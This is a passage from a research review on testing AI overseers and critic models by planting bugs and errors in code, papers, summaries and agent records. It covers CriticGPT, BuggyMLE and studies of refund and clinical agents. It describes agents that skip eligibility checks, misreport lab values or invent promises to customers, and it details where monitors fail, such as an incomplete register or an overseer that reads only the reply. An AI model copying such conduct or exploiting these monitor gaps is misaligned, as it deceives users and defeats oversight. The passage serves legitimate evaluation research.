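For code, a failing test is usually the most convincing check. MegaBugFix relies on it entirely. In *BuggyMLE*, an AI agent explores a project and inserts bugs wherever they fit, subject to a quota of files, places and lines to change. The researchers accept the altered project if it crashes or if its score worsens by more than three standard deviations of the clean project's scores across runs. If they haven't measured that variation, the score has to worsen by 10%. If the altered project doesn't meet these criteria, the agent gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

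An agent with a quota of bugs to plant may fill part of it with harmless changes. These can't be detected from the overall score, because one serious bug is enough to lower it. So Wu and colleagues added a second stage, the Oracle. It first undoes the edits, starting with those most likely to matter, until the score recovers. Then it applies each edit alone to the clean project and runs the project.

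Of the 364 edits in the first version of their benchmark, 97 (27%) had no material effect on the test score when made alone. An overseer that rightly ignored those edits would have seemed to miss more than a quarter of the bugs. The researchers removed nearly all of them from the versions with one, five and ten bugs. But testing each edit alone could wrongly exclude real bugs, since two edits that do harm only in combination would both look harmless.

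The choice of score also affects whether a planted bug looks harmful. One bug left a project's own validation score at 0.953 but cut its score on held-out test data to 0.017. A researcher who checked only the validation score would have mistaken this serious bug for a harmless edit and discarded it.

A lower score shows that an edit does harm, but not that anybody would make it by accident. Claude Opus 5 therefore rated the 364 edits from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could make them by mistake, and the average was 3.4. The ratings correspond to quite different kinds of bug:

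- **Rated 1:** open sabotage. The agent writes an invented assumption about the layout of the data into the code, with a comment to justify it.
- **Rated 2 or 3:** a real technique in the wrong place. The code rounds predicted probabilities to 0 or 1, although the score depends on how well the predictions rank the cases.
- **Rated 4 or 5:** a believable slip. The code switches a neural network into training mode only once, before the first round of training. The validation check after that round switches it out again, so 44 of the 45 rounds run in the wrong mode.

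A machine-learning practitioner who hadn't seen the plausibility ratings judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in real projects. All ten models that the researchers examined bug by bug were worst at repairing bugs rated 4 or 5. Repair isn't the same as detection, but a test full of obvious sabotage would probably overstate an overseer's ability to catch realistic flaws.

### Checking flaws by reading

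Most papers have no test that would fail when someone plants a flaw in them. Zubeldia and colleagues use a program to check that the text to be replaced occurs exactly once, that the replacement differs from it, that the citation markers are intact and that the document still compiles. These checks confirm that the text was edited, but they don't show that the edit introduced an error.

Many of the planted errors can be verified from the text itself because they contradict another passage. One paper reported a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered version gives 6 minutes, which would be a speedup of only 130 times and so contradicts the reported 200. A reader can verify this flaw by division, without knowing any astrophysics.

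Other flaws need expert review. In *FLAWS*, two models planted errors, and people who examined 59 from each judged 90% of one model's and 97% of the other's to be valid. Most of the rest restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. Reviewers for Dycke and Gurevych found that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. But they agreed with each other on this question only slightly more than expected by chance, partly because of edits such as inserting the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim.

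Planted flaws that aren't real errors limit the detection rate that even a perfect overseer can reach. Suppose reviewers check 100 planted errors and judge 85 valid, 5 not errors and 10 ambiguous. An overseer that flagged every real error and nothing else would score between 85% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones are real. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, and the best system they tested caught 71.6%. If their errors were valid in the same proportions, and none of the catches was an invalid edit, that system caught between 75% and 84% of the valid errors.

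### Filtering for difficulty

Models did so well on Litvak's first batch of errors that the test wasn't useful. To make harder ones, Litvak deleted text, such as a sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. But it is harder to show that an omission is an error. One of the seven was the absence of disclosures about preregistration and unreported measures, which an honest paper might well lack.

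*FLAWS* automates the filter. After a model plants an error, a fresh copy of the same model is told that the altered paper contains an error and reads it. If the copy finds the error, the researchers discard it. After this and the earlier checks, 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT 5 remained.

The flaws that remain after such a filter are ones that a particular model missed, so researchers can use them to compare overseers but not to estimate how many unfiltered planted flaws an overseer would catch. Even the comparison may be unfair to the model that did the filtering, which is a good reason to filter with more than one model, as *FLAWS* does.

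The filter can also raise the share of invalid flaws, because an edit that isn't an error is hard to find too. Suppose 5 of 100 edits are harmless, and the filter removes 90 of the 95 real flaws but none of the harmless edits. Half of the remaining edits are harmless. The human checks suggest that nothing this bad happened in *FLAWS*, but it seems wise to do the expert review after filtering.

### Harmless control edits

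An overseer can flag even a valid planted flaw for the wrong reason, if it reacts to signs of editing instead of to the error. Researchers test for this with control edits, which change the text without making it wrong. Ghafouri, for example, made harmless edits to medical agents' records.

Dycke and Gurevych made four kinds of harmless edit as controls. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes, or moved captions and tables around. The controls changed a similar amount of text to the edits that damaged the reasoning. Automatic reviewers wrote quite different reviews even after harmless edits. Depending on the reviewer, the reviews before and after the edit shared only 27% to 57% of the points made in either. Without controls, a researcher could easily have mistaken a new criticism for a reaction to the planted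 flaw.

Suppose an overseer flags 40% of the parents, 50% of the versions with a control edit and 70% of the versions with a planted flaw. Paired discrimination is 30 points (70 minus 40). Editing alone accounts for 10 of those points, and the error itself accounts for the other 20.

A control edit is useful only if it resembles the planted flaw in everything except the harm. Ideally, the same editor makes both edits, to the same passage and of about the same size. Dycke and Gurevych used one model for the control edits and another for the harmful ones, so an overseer could have told them apart by style. In code, an equivalent mutant makes a good control. For example, changing `window < 1` to `window <= 0` in the moving-average function tests whether an overseer objects to any change in that line.

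### When nobody can grade the parent

Making and checking a planted flaw is harder when the original is itself a piece of AI work that nobody can check. Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that some of their accepted papers may have been unsound to begin with, and they average over many papers to reduce the noise. Averaging smooths out random differences between papers, but if some share of the edits does no harm, the measured effect will be too small however many papers there are.

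An edit does not always add a flaw. It may change a passage that was already wrong, replacing one false number with another. A good overseer will then flag both versions, and the pair will contribute nothing to paired discrimination. An edit may even repair an error. Suppose the model had written `values[i - window + 1]` in the moving-average function. A rule that lowers the index by one would correct the function, and the researcher would record the correction as a planted bug.

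Running the work doesn't fully settle whether a planted edit is a flaw. The Oracle in *BuggyMLE* has a separate label for edits that improve the score, so it can catch some accidental repairs. But a repair can also lower the score. Some machine-learning projects have target leakage, where information about the right answers slips into the data the model learns from and makes its score too high. Fixing the leak would lower the score, so the fix would be mistaken for a bug. Wu and colleagues excluded 16 projects from training because unusually high scores made them suspect leakage, but a leak that raised the score less could escape this check.

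In other cases the edit breaks the reasoning but leaves the conclusion true. Suppose a proof contains the step "24 is a multiple of 8, so it is a multiple of 4", and a researcher changes the 8 to a 2. 24 is still a multiple of 4, but this doesn't follow from its being a multiple of 2. The researcher can be certain this is a flaw, regardless of the rest of the proof. The researcher only has to tell the overseer that the reasoning counts, since an overseer that checks only conclusions would be right to pass the step.

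Contradictions are certain for a similar reason. If a figure disagrees with the table it summarizes, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to know which. Claims about the world outside the document don't have this advantage. The examples that Zubeldia and colleagues give from their astrophysics papers include flaws of both kinds:

| Planted change | Certain if nobody has graded the paper? |
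|---|---|
| A sentence splits a whole into 40% and "the remaining 75%" | Yes, because the parts exceed 100% |
| A sum of terms divided by *n*² starts at *n* = 0 instead of 1 | Yes, because the first term divides by zero |
| A probability quoted from another paper rises from 14.3% to 16.5% | Only after somebody opens the other paper |
| A count in a table falls from 47,279 to 47,269 galaxies | Not from the total of about 290,000 in the abstract, which is too rough to show a difference of ten |
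| A new remark reports poor results in "preliminary checks" | No, because the checks may have happened |

Planting a contradiction still requires some care, because the two passages have to agree in the parent. Otherwise, the edit might remove a mismatch instead of creating one. Somebody can check this by reading only those two passages. The answer key should also accept either passage as the location of the flaw, because an overseer that blames the unedited one may be correct if the original figure was wrong and the table right, or the reverse.

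Researchers planting flaws in ungraded work need to be certain that each one is a flaw, which limits what they can plant. Contradictions, impossible sums and invalid inferences are safe choices because a reader can confirm them from a few lines. Usually only an expert can confirm a poor choice of method, a missing caveat or a false result that is consistent with the rest of the work, and sometimes even an expert can't.

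## Flaws planted in summaries and code

Two OpenAI experiments, published in 2022 and 2024, used planted flaws to study AI oversight. In both, people wrote the flaws and recorded what was wrong. The first used summaries of stories and articles, and the second used code that ChatGPT had written.

### Misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a large language model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw. They mainly studied summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. For example, one summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game.

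In the experiment, contractors wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Each question had three summaries, one written by the critique-writing model, one written honestly by a person, and one written by the same person to mislead. The misleading summary had to be clearly and severely wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. It might contradict something the text only implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The writer also recorded the flaw.

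Each summary went to two contractors. One worked alone, and the other also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. This made six conditions, with a different person in each. Each misleading summary was written from scratch, so it could differ from the honest one in many ways besides the recorded flaw. This rules out a clean paired comparison, but the researchers could still score whether contractors caught the recorded flaw.

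Contractors who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticize in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for contractors working alone. But they might just have been accepting false critiques. Without ground truth, Saunders and colleagues couldn't tell a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. So they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check whether each contractor had found the recorded flaw, and whether the contractor's critiques were valid:

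| Misleading summaries | Working alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor found the recorded flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error if the two rates are independent. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that contractors weren't simply accepting whatever the model proposed.

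In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws even with help. That seems like a lot for a task that, according to the paper, takes people only about 10 minutes. The instructions may be partly responsible. They told contractors to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some may not have reached the sentences that the summaries contradicted.

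Saunders and colleagues also measured the discriminator-critique gap. On summaries, models were better at detecting flawed answers than at explaining the flaws, and the gap was about the same for larger models. Models were also better at detection on a logic puzzle, but they did better with critiques on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to Python code written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique code. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

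For most of the training data, a contractor first planted a bug in ChatGPT's answer, a step the paper calls tampering. In the paper's illustration, the answer includes a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line to `return [[]] * n`. The output looks the same when printed, but all *n* entries are now the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

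After planting a bug, the contractor had three more tasks:

1. Describe the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. Get three critiques of the altered code from a model, and check that at least one of them misses the bug. If the model finds the bug too easily, plant a trickier one.
3. Rank four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description.

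The check in the second step is fairly lenient. A bug that the model catches half the time passes the check 88% of the time, and even one it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time. The researchers also didn't enforce the rule strictly. They still found that the bugs became noticeably subtler, both for themselves and for the models. They replaced the model twice during data collection, so ChatGPT tended to miss many of the bugs and an early CriticGPT tended to miss many others.

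For comparison, contractors also reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

### Catches and false problems

Other contractors read each critique alongside the description of the planted bug and rated whether the critique included it. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that, without the special training, a model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT's detection rate.

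The researchers thought people did poorly mainly because people wrote shorter reviews than the models. Some reviewers also did not know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers thought some people could surely beat the models, but these reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors who worked on ChatGPT.

The models also reported many more false problems and trivial complaints than people did, though CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. A longer critique is more likely to mention the planted bug, but also to mention a bug that doesn't exist. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance with a search procedure that generated 28 critiques and picked the one with the best score. The score combined the reward model's rating with a bonus for each passage of code the critique quoted. A larger bonus produced more complete critiques with more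 false problems.

Both of the paper's main test sets contained only code with known bugs. Raters could judge whether a particular complaint was false, but the tests couldn't show how often CriticGPT would object to correct code.

In a separate trial, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Contractors working with the model wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were about as complete as the model's own and included fewer false problems. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading about a bug the model invented.

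On natural bugs that someone had already found, contractors preferred the human-CriticGPT team's critique to an unaided person's 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, roughly 56% to 65% for the team and 58% to 67% for CriticGPT, so the test doesn't show that either was better than the other.

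McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

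### Why a recorded bug helps raters agree

Raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was complete or contained a false problem. To judge completeness, a rater has to know about every serious bug in the code, which is what people need help with. A rater checking for a planted bug only has to compare the critique with a description of that bug. In the list example, the rater looks for a statement that all the entries are the same list.

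Raters also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a planted bug. This comparison is less controlled, because the code without descriptions came from a different sample.

Critics are harder to train when raters disagree, because the reward model is trained on the raters' rankings. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, as graded by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that less consistent rankings produced a worse reward model.

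A record of the planted bug also helps grade repairs. Wu and colleagues planted bugs in machine-learning projects and had a model check each repair against a list of the edits that did measurable harm. An agent that changes only harmless edits gets no credit, even if the project's score recovers.

### Classifiers trained to spot tampering

If tampering leaves recognizable traces, a critic could learn to spot them instead of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues looked for obvious traces by training classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models could barely do it, and accuracy rose steadily with model size.

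This suggests that the edits left no simple giveaway, such as a telltale comment, though they may have left subtler traces. A large classifier might succeed because it understands the bugs or because it recognizes a person's edit in code that a model wrote, and its accuracy alone can't show which. Harmless edits by the same contractors would have helped separate these explanations.

The researchers also hoped to use the classifiers to estimate how well a model can detect flaws it doesn't mention. But critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. So a classifier's failure to recognize a flaw doesn't show that a critic built from a similar model will miss it.

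### Inserted bugs and bugs that people had already caught

McAleese and colleagues compared the planted bugs with natural ones from ChatGPT's training data. Each natural bug came from code that a contractor had rated low and in which they had pointed out a clear problem. Human critiques were more often complete for code with natural bugs than for code with planted ones, and raters judged the planted bugs to be more severe.

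Planted bugs are not always harder to catch than natural ones. In Mahmud's circuits, they were easier. In the CriticGPT comparison, somebody had already caught every natural bug, which favored easier ones. In the earlier example of 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard, a second reviewer would find about 82% of the flaws that the first had caught, but only 50% of the full 100. The selection of planted bugs favored harder ones, because contractors had tried to choose bugs that a model would sometimes miss.

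Lists of natural flaws can be very incomplete. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), researchers searched the same 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) several times for problems that a reviewer ought to report. Each search found real problems that the previous one had missed, and the list showed no sign of nearing completion. In 41 cases, at least three review tools raised the same concern and it wasn't on the list. An overseer's detection rate on such a list is weak evidence of how well it catches problems that aren't listed.

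### What CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

Training on planted bugs helped CriticGPT find natural ones. McAleese and colleagues compared it with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary data. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT caught more of the natural bugs that people had already detected, and a larger share of its complaints were correct.

But CriticGPT's advantage over the full version of ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search procedure, its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than those of the full ChatGPT, which had much more training.

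The training method probably encourages this. If contractors rarely plant a certain type of error, a critic that mentions such errors will rarely get credit for catching a planted bug, but will still risk a penalty for a trivial or false complaint. It might therefore learn not to mention them. A researcher who tests the critic only on more bugs from the same contractors won't notice, because the test will also contain few errors of that type. For most of the project, the main measure of progress was the detection rate on planted bugs.

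CriticGPT's developers also tried using naturally occurring bugs in solutions to hard competition problems, where test suites could show which solutions were correct. They sampled ChatGPT many times to collect pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair without running any code. Critiques from an early model did not significantly help them.

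McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they used far more computation to find the solutions than to criticize them. They needed many samples to get a correct solution, but showed contractors only one critique of each. Combining several reviews might help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test on 1,000 pull requests in which this raised F1 (a score based on both the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct) by up to 44%. It isn't clear whether this would work on bugs as hard as those in the competition code.

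The paper lists other limits. The code was usually short and never spanned several files, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which are hard to describe as a single error in one place. They suggested that models could plant the bugs in future, since those bugs might be more like the mistakes models ordinarily make.

### Training critics on flaws that models plant

Later attempts to train models on planted errors have had mixed results. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on errors it had planted in correct solutions to mathematics problems. The model's critiques of solutions led to correct answers 53.0% of the time before training and 49.0% after training on the full set of planted errors. When the model instead learned from critiques of naturally flawed and sound solutions, written with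 a correct solution for reference, the figure was 58.3%. The planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic slips and confused variables.

A model can learn to plant better errors by competing against a critic. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to plant errors in mathematical reasoning and another copy, the critic, to catch them. To check that an edit did harm, they had a third model finish the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. They kept the edit only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeeded and none from the altered step did. They rewarded the first copy when the critic missed a harmful error, and the critic when it caught one.

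This training improved the critic's accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a collection of natural errors that people had marked in models' solutions. The test had equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. On DeltaBench, which has longer chains of reasoning, accuracy also rose, from 54.9% to 60.5%. But the share of errors the critic caught there fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms.

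The two copies also had to be fairly evenly matched. After one round of training, the error-planting copy fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and training the critic on the resulting data lowered its accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got their best result by pairing the same error-planting copy with an earlier critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

Competition can also produce unrealistic flaws. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), a single model learns both to plant bugs and to fix them. The model is rewarded for any bug that makes the program fail unit tests, even one a programmer would be unlikely to write, and the planted bugs drifted away from realistic ones. To counter this, the researchers tied the planted bugs to a set of reference bugs during training. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses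 a similar contest in which a model damages part of its own reasoning and then learns to recover the correct answer.

Another way to get realistic bugs is to let a model make them by accident. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) asked coding agents to add a feature to a program and kept the cases where the change broke existing tests. A model trained to repair these bugs did 2% better than models trained on other bug collections, with 1,200 examples instead of 3,000. The gain is small and is in repair rather than detection, but it is some evidence that accidental bugs make better training data.

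People can find it hard to tell real bugs from ones a model made for a dataset. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers labeled real bugs from GitHub and bugs made by a model, and were right 55% of the time. They labeled 65% of the real bugs as real, but also 55% of the synthetic ones. An overseer might still catch the two kinds at different rates, since bugs that look equally believable can differ in how hard they are to notice.

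A critic trained only on work with planted flaws may learn to object to everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) plants small bugs in Python functions, and guards against this by including correct programs in half of the training prompts. The model gets a reward for giving an input on which a buggy program fails, a smaller reward for calling any program correct, and nothing for a counterexample that doesn't work. Claiming a bug therefore has a higher expected reward only when the model has a good enough chance of demonstrating it.

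### Critics trained or tested without planted flaws

Researchers may not need to plant flaws if they can run the work. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains critics on coding agents' own attempts, using unit tests to label each attempt as a success or a failure. The flaws occur naturally, but the method is limited to work that has tests. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also trains a code critic on test results, and gives refactoring and documentation as examples of tasks that would need another way to check the answer.

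*CIVER* (2026) repairs flaws instead of planting them. It fixes the problem that a critique describes and measures how much its score for the critique changes. The score should change a lot after the repair and very little after an unrelated edit, which serves as a control. In matched pairs of defective and repaired code, *CIVER* told the two apart 77% of the time.

OpenAI's later work put more emphasis on everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described a code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs. They wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. For the new reviewer, they accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

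Trębacz and colleagues measured the new reviewer's detection rate on problems that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found more of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use this test to evaluate new findings without further human checks. The test also leaves out any problem that the earlier model missed, so it has the same selection bias as the natural bugs in the CriticGPT experiment.

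In actual use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. The author changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. These figures give some idea of how useful the comments were, but they don't cover bugs the reviewer did not comment on.

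## Flaws planted in the records of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, then gives a final answer. At each step it may write out its reasoning, call a tool, such as a database search or a payment system, and read the tool's response. The record of the steps and the answer is also called a transcript, trace or trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. For example, an agent may tell a user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

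A flaw in an agent's steps may not change its final answer. Suppose an agent must check that a customer is eligible before it refunds an order. If it skips the check and the customer happens to be eligible, the refund and the reply are the same as if it had checked, but the next customer may not be eligible. An overseer who reads only the reply can't catch this flaw, but can still get a respectable detection rate in a careless experiment.

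### Flags on flaws the overseer could not see

Mohammadi measured this effect with a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the authorized amount or pass the case to a person, and reply. A script plays the agent and follows the procedure perfectly. To plant a flaw, a program changes one step in the script's list of tool calls and runs the list again, so the altered record contains real tool responses. The simulated payment system doesn't check eligibility, so an agent that skips the check can still issue a refund.

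Mohammadi planted 50 flaws of each of six types and gave the records to Qwen2.5 14B, an open model small enough to run on a workstation. In one condition, the model received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. In the other, it received the whole record and instructions to check each step.

| Planted flaw | Does the reply change? | Flagged from request and reply | Flagged when checking each step |
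|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the request | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean records) | – | 33% | 0% |

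For the first four types, the overseer that saw only the reply received the same text for the flawed version as for its parent. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these flaws, but it flagged their parents just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero for all four.

The rates differ because of where the flaws were planted. The overseer often flagged refunds even when nothing was wrong. It flagged 13 of 17 clean records with a full refund, but none of the 50 clean records in which the agent correctly refused one because the item was non-refundable, the deadline had passed or the order belonged to somebody else. A flaw such as refunding the wrong amount can only be planted in a record with a refund, so the overseer's tendency to flag refunds raised the rate for that flaw. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the rates for the four types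 fell to between 20% and 26%, although the overseer's input hadn't changed.

Sorting the flaws by seriousness doesn't solve the problem, because the raw rates still overstate how well the overseer catches the serious ones. It flagged 84% of the flaws that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't, but after subtracting the flags on parents, those figures fall to 39 and 5 percentage points. The remaining discrimination comes entirely from the two types of flaw that change the reply.

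### Seeing the steps and checking them

The overseer that checked each step had more to read and different instructions. To separate these two advantages, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of material and instructions. On flaws that left the reply unchanged, paired discrimination was about zero whenever the overseer saw only the reply, even if it was told to check each step. When the overseer saw the full record, paired discrimination was 0.69 if it was told to judge only the reply and 1.00 if it was told to check each step.

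The instructions mattered only for the less obvious flaws. An overseer that saw every step but was told to judge the reply still flagged all 100 refunds the agent made without a check or for the wrong amount. It flagged 32 of the 50 requests for a nonexistent product's policy and only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

Seeing the steps did not help much with invented promises. In one altered record, the agent told the customer that it had canceled a subscription, but the cancellation appears nowhere else in the record. The overseer went through all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the record. In at least 11 of the 41 cases where it missed an invented promise, the overseer mentioned the promise in its explanation and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three runs of the same model didn't help either, mostly because the runs missed the same flaws.

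Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 cases. A rule-based checker found flaws in 13 of the records, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking overseer caught 6 of these natural flaws, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of testing. The planted stops all ended with the agent promising to get back to the customer, which made it fairly clear that the work was unfinished. In the seven natural cases the overseer missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote as if it had resolved the request. Thirteen records are too few for a precise comparison, and the same model was both agent and overseer, but the example shows that a planted flaw can be the same type as a natural one and still be much easier to catch.

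### Errors in clinical records

Ghafouri applied Mohammadi's design to agents that work with electronic health records. Most of the tasks come from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated hospital records system. In a typical task, the agent looks up a patient's magnesium level and orders a replacement dose if the level is low.

From 193 parents, Ghafouri made 416 altered records with one flaw each. The eight types of flaw were:

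- using the wrong patient's record
- making a dose ten times too large or too small
- giving a dose or measurement in the wrong unit
- acting against a laboratory result
- skipping a required laboratory check
- misreporting a value
- claiming to have placed an order that was never placed
- entering the wrong code for a test, drug or referral

Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, acted as overseers. The table averages their results when they had instructions to check each step:

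| What the overseer saw | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When told to give an overall verdict instead, overseers that saw only the answer flagged 56% of correct records and still couldn't tell flawed records from correct ones, even when the flaw changed the answer. This makes sense, because an overseer that can't look up a laboratory result will find a false value as plausible as the true one. Overseers that also saw the system's responses could compare the answer with them, and raised far fewer false alarms.

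With full records, paired discrimination over all 416 flaws was 0.75. It was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for the other four types. Harmless control edits had little effect on the overseers' verdicts.

Misreported values were the hardest to catch, at 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from overseers that had passed such records. In nine, the overseer acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record but didn't treat this as a reason to flag the agent's record. A stricter instruction might lead overseers to flag some of these records, but it would probably also cause more false alarms.

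On average, the overseers flagged 95% of the records with a skipped laboratory check. But paired discrimination for this type of flaw was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the parents of those records.

### Combining overseers

Combining all six of Ghafouri's overseer models raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for each of the best two, because the models tended to miss the same flaws. MedGemma 27B, a medically trained version of Gemma 3 27B, did worse than the general model. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other overseer missed any.

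A rule-based checker with access to the patient records complemented the models better, because it missed different flaws. It caught every wrong patient, wrong dose and skipped laboratory check, but none of the wrong codes and only 30% of the wrong units. The models caught nearly all of the wrong codes and units. A majority vote of the models caught 87% of all flaws, the checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. MedAgentBench's own grader caught 91% but accepted all 38 records with a skipped check.

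The 97% is weak evidence about false alarms, because only records that passed the checker could become parents. The checker therefore couldn't raise a false alarm on any parent, however often it might do so in ordinary use. Mohammadi's experiment shows how much false alarms can depend on the records being checked. An extra rule that required the exact order of steps in the script caught all 50 repeated order lookups and flagged no clean scripted records. When a model played the agent, the same rule flagged 27 of 47 records in which the main checker had found nothing wrong. Ghafouri's checker seems less prone to false alarms. It flagged only 9 of 587 agent runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, and in those nine the agent had made a decision without retrieving the laboratory result that would justify it.

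The exact rates may not hold for other agents or other work. Each study used one simulated environment, short tasks and one flaw per record, whereas a real agent's early mistake often causes later ones. Ghafouri assigned the severity of each flaw by rule, without review by clinicians. Only 12 flaws were in the most severe category, and nine were wrong doses, so the study can't show whether overseers are better at catching dangerous flaws in general.

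### When extra material lowers detection

Giving an overseer more material doesn't always help. In Ghafouri's study, adding the agent's own reasoning lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. This may be because the false value is repeated confidently in the reasoning, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Shah and colleagues found a much larger effect when the extra material was incomplete. In their test with replaced technical standards, the overseers always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards. In some trials, they also saw a line from a register that listed which standards were still in force. The researchers had deleted half the register's entries, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as current.

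| Overseer | Caught without the register | Caught with the incomplete register | Caught with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

For most of the flaws they missed, the overseers made no comment, not even to note that the register and the documents seemed to disagree. With the warning, they caught the flaws again, but they also went back to raising false alarms about standards that a newer standard had updated without replacing. They therefore seem to have returned to ignoring the register, rather than learning to weigh it against the documents.

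An overseer may also become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tests overseers on shorter and longer parts of agents' plans before the agents carry them out. False rejections of sound plans rose even though the instructions required every rejection to name a specific fault at a specific step. The researchers had committed in advance to reporting catches only alongside false rejections.

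### Flaws of omission

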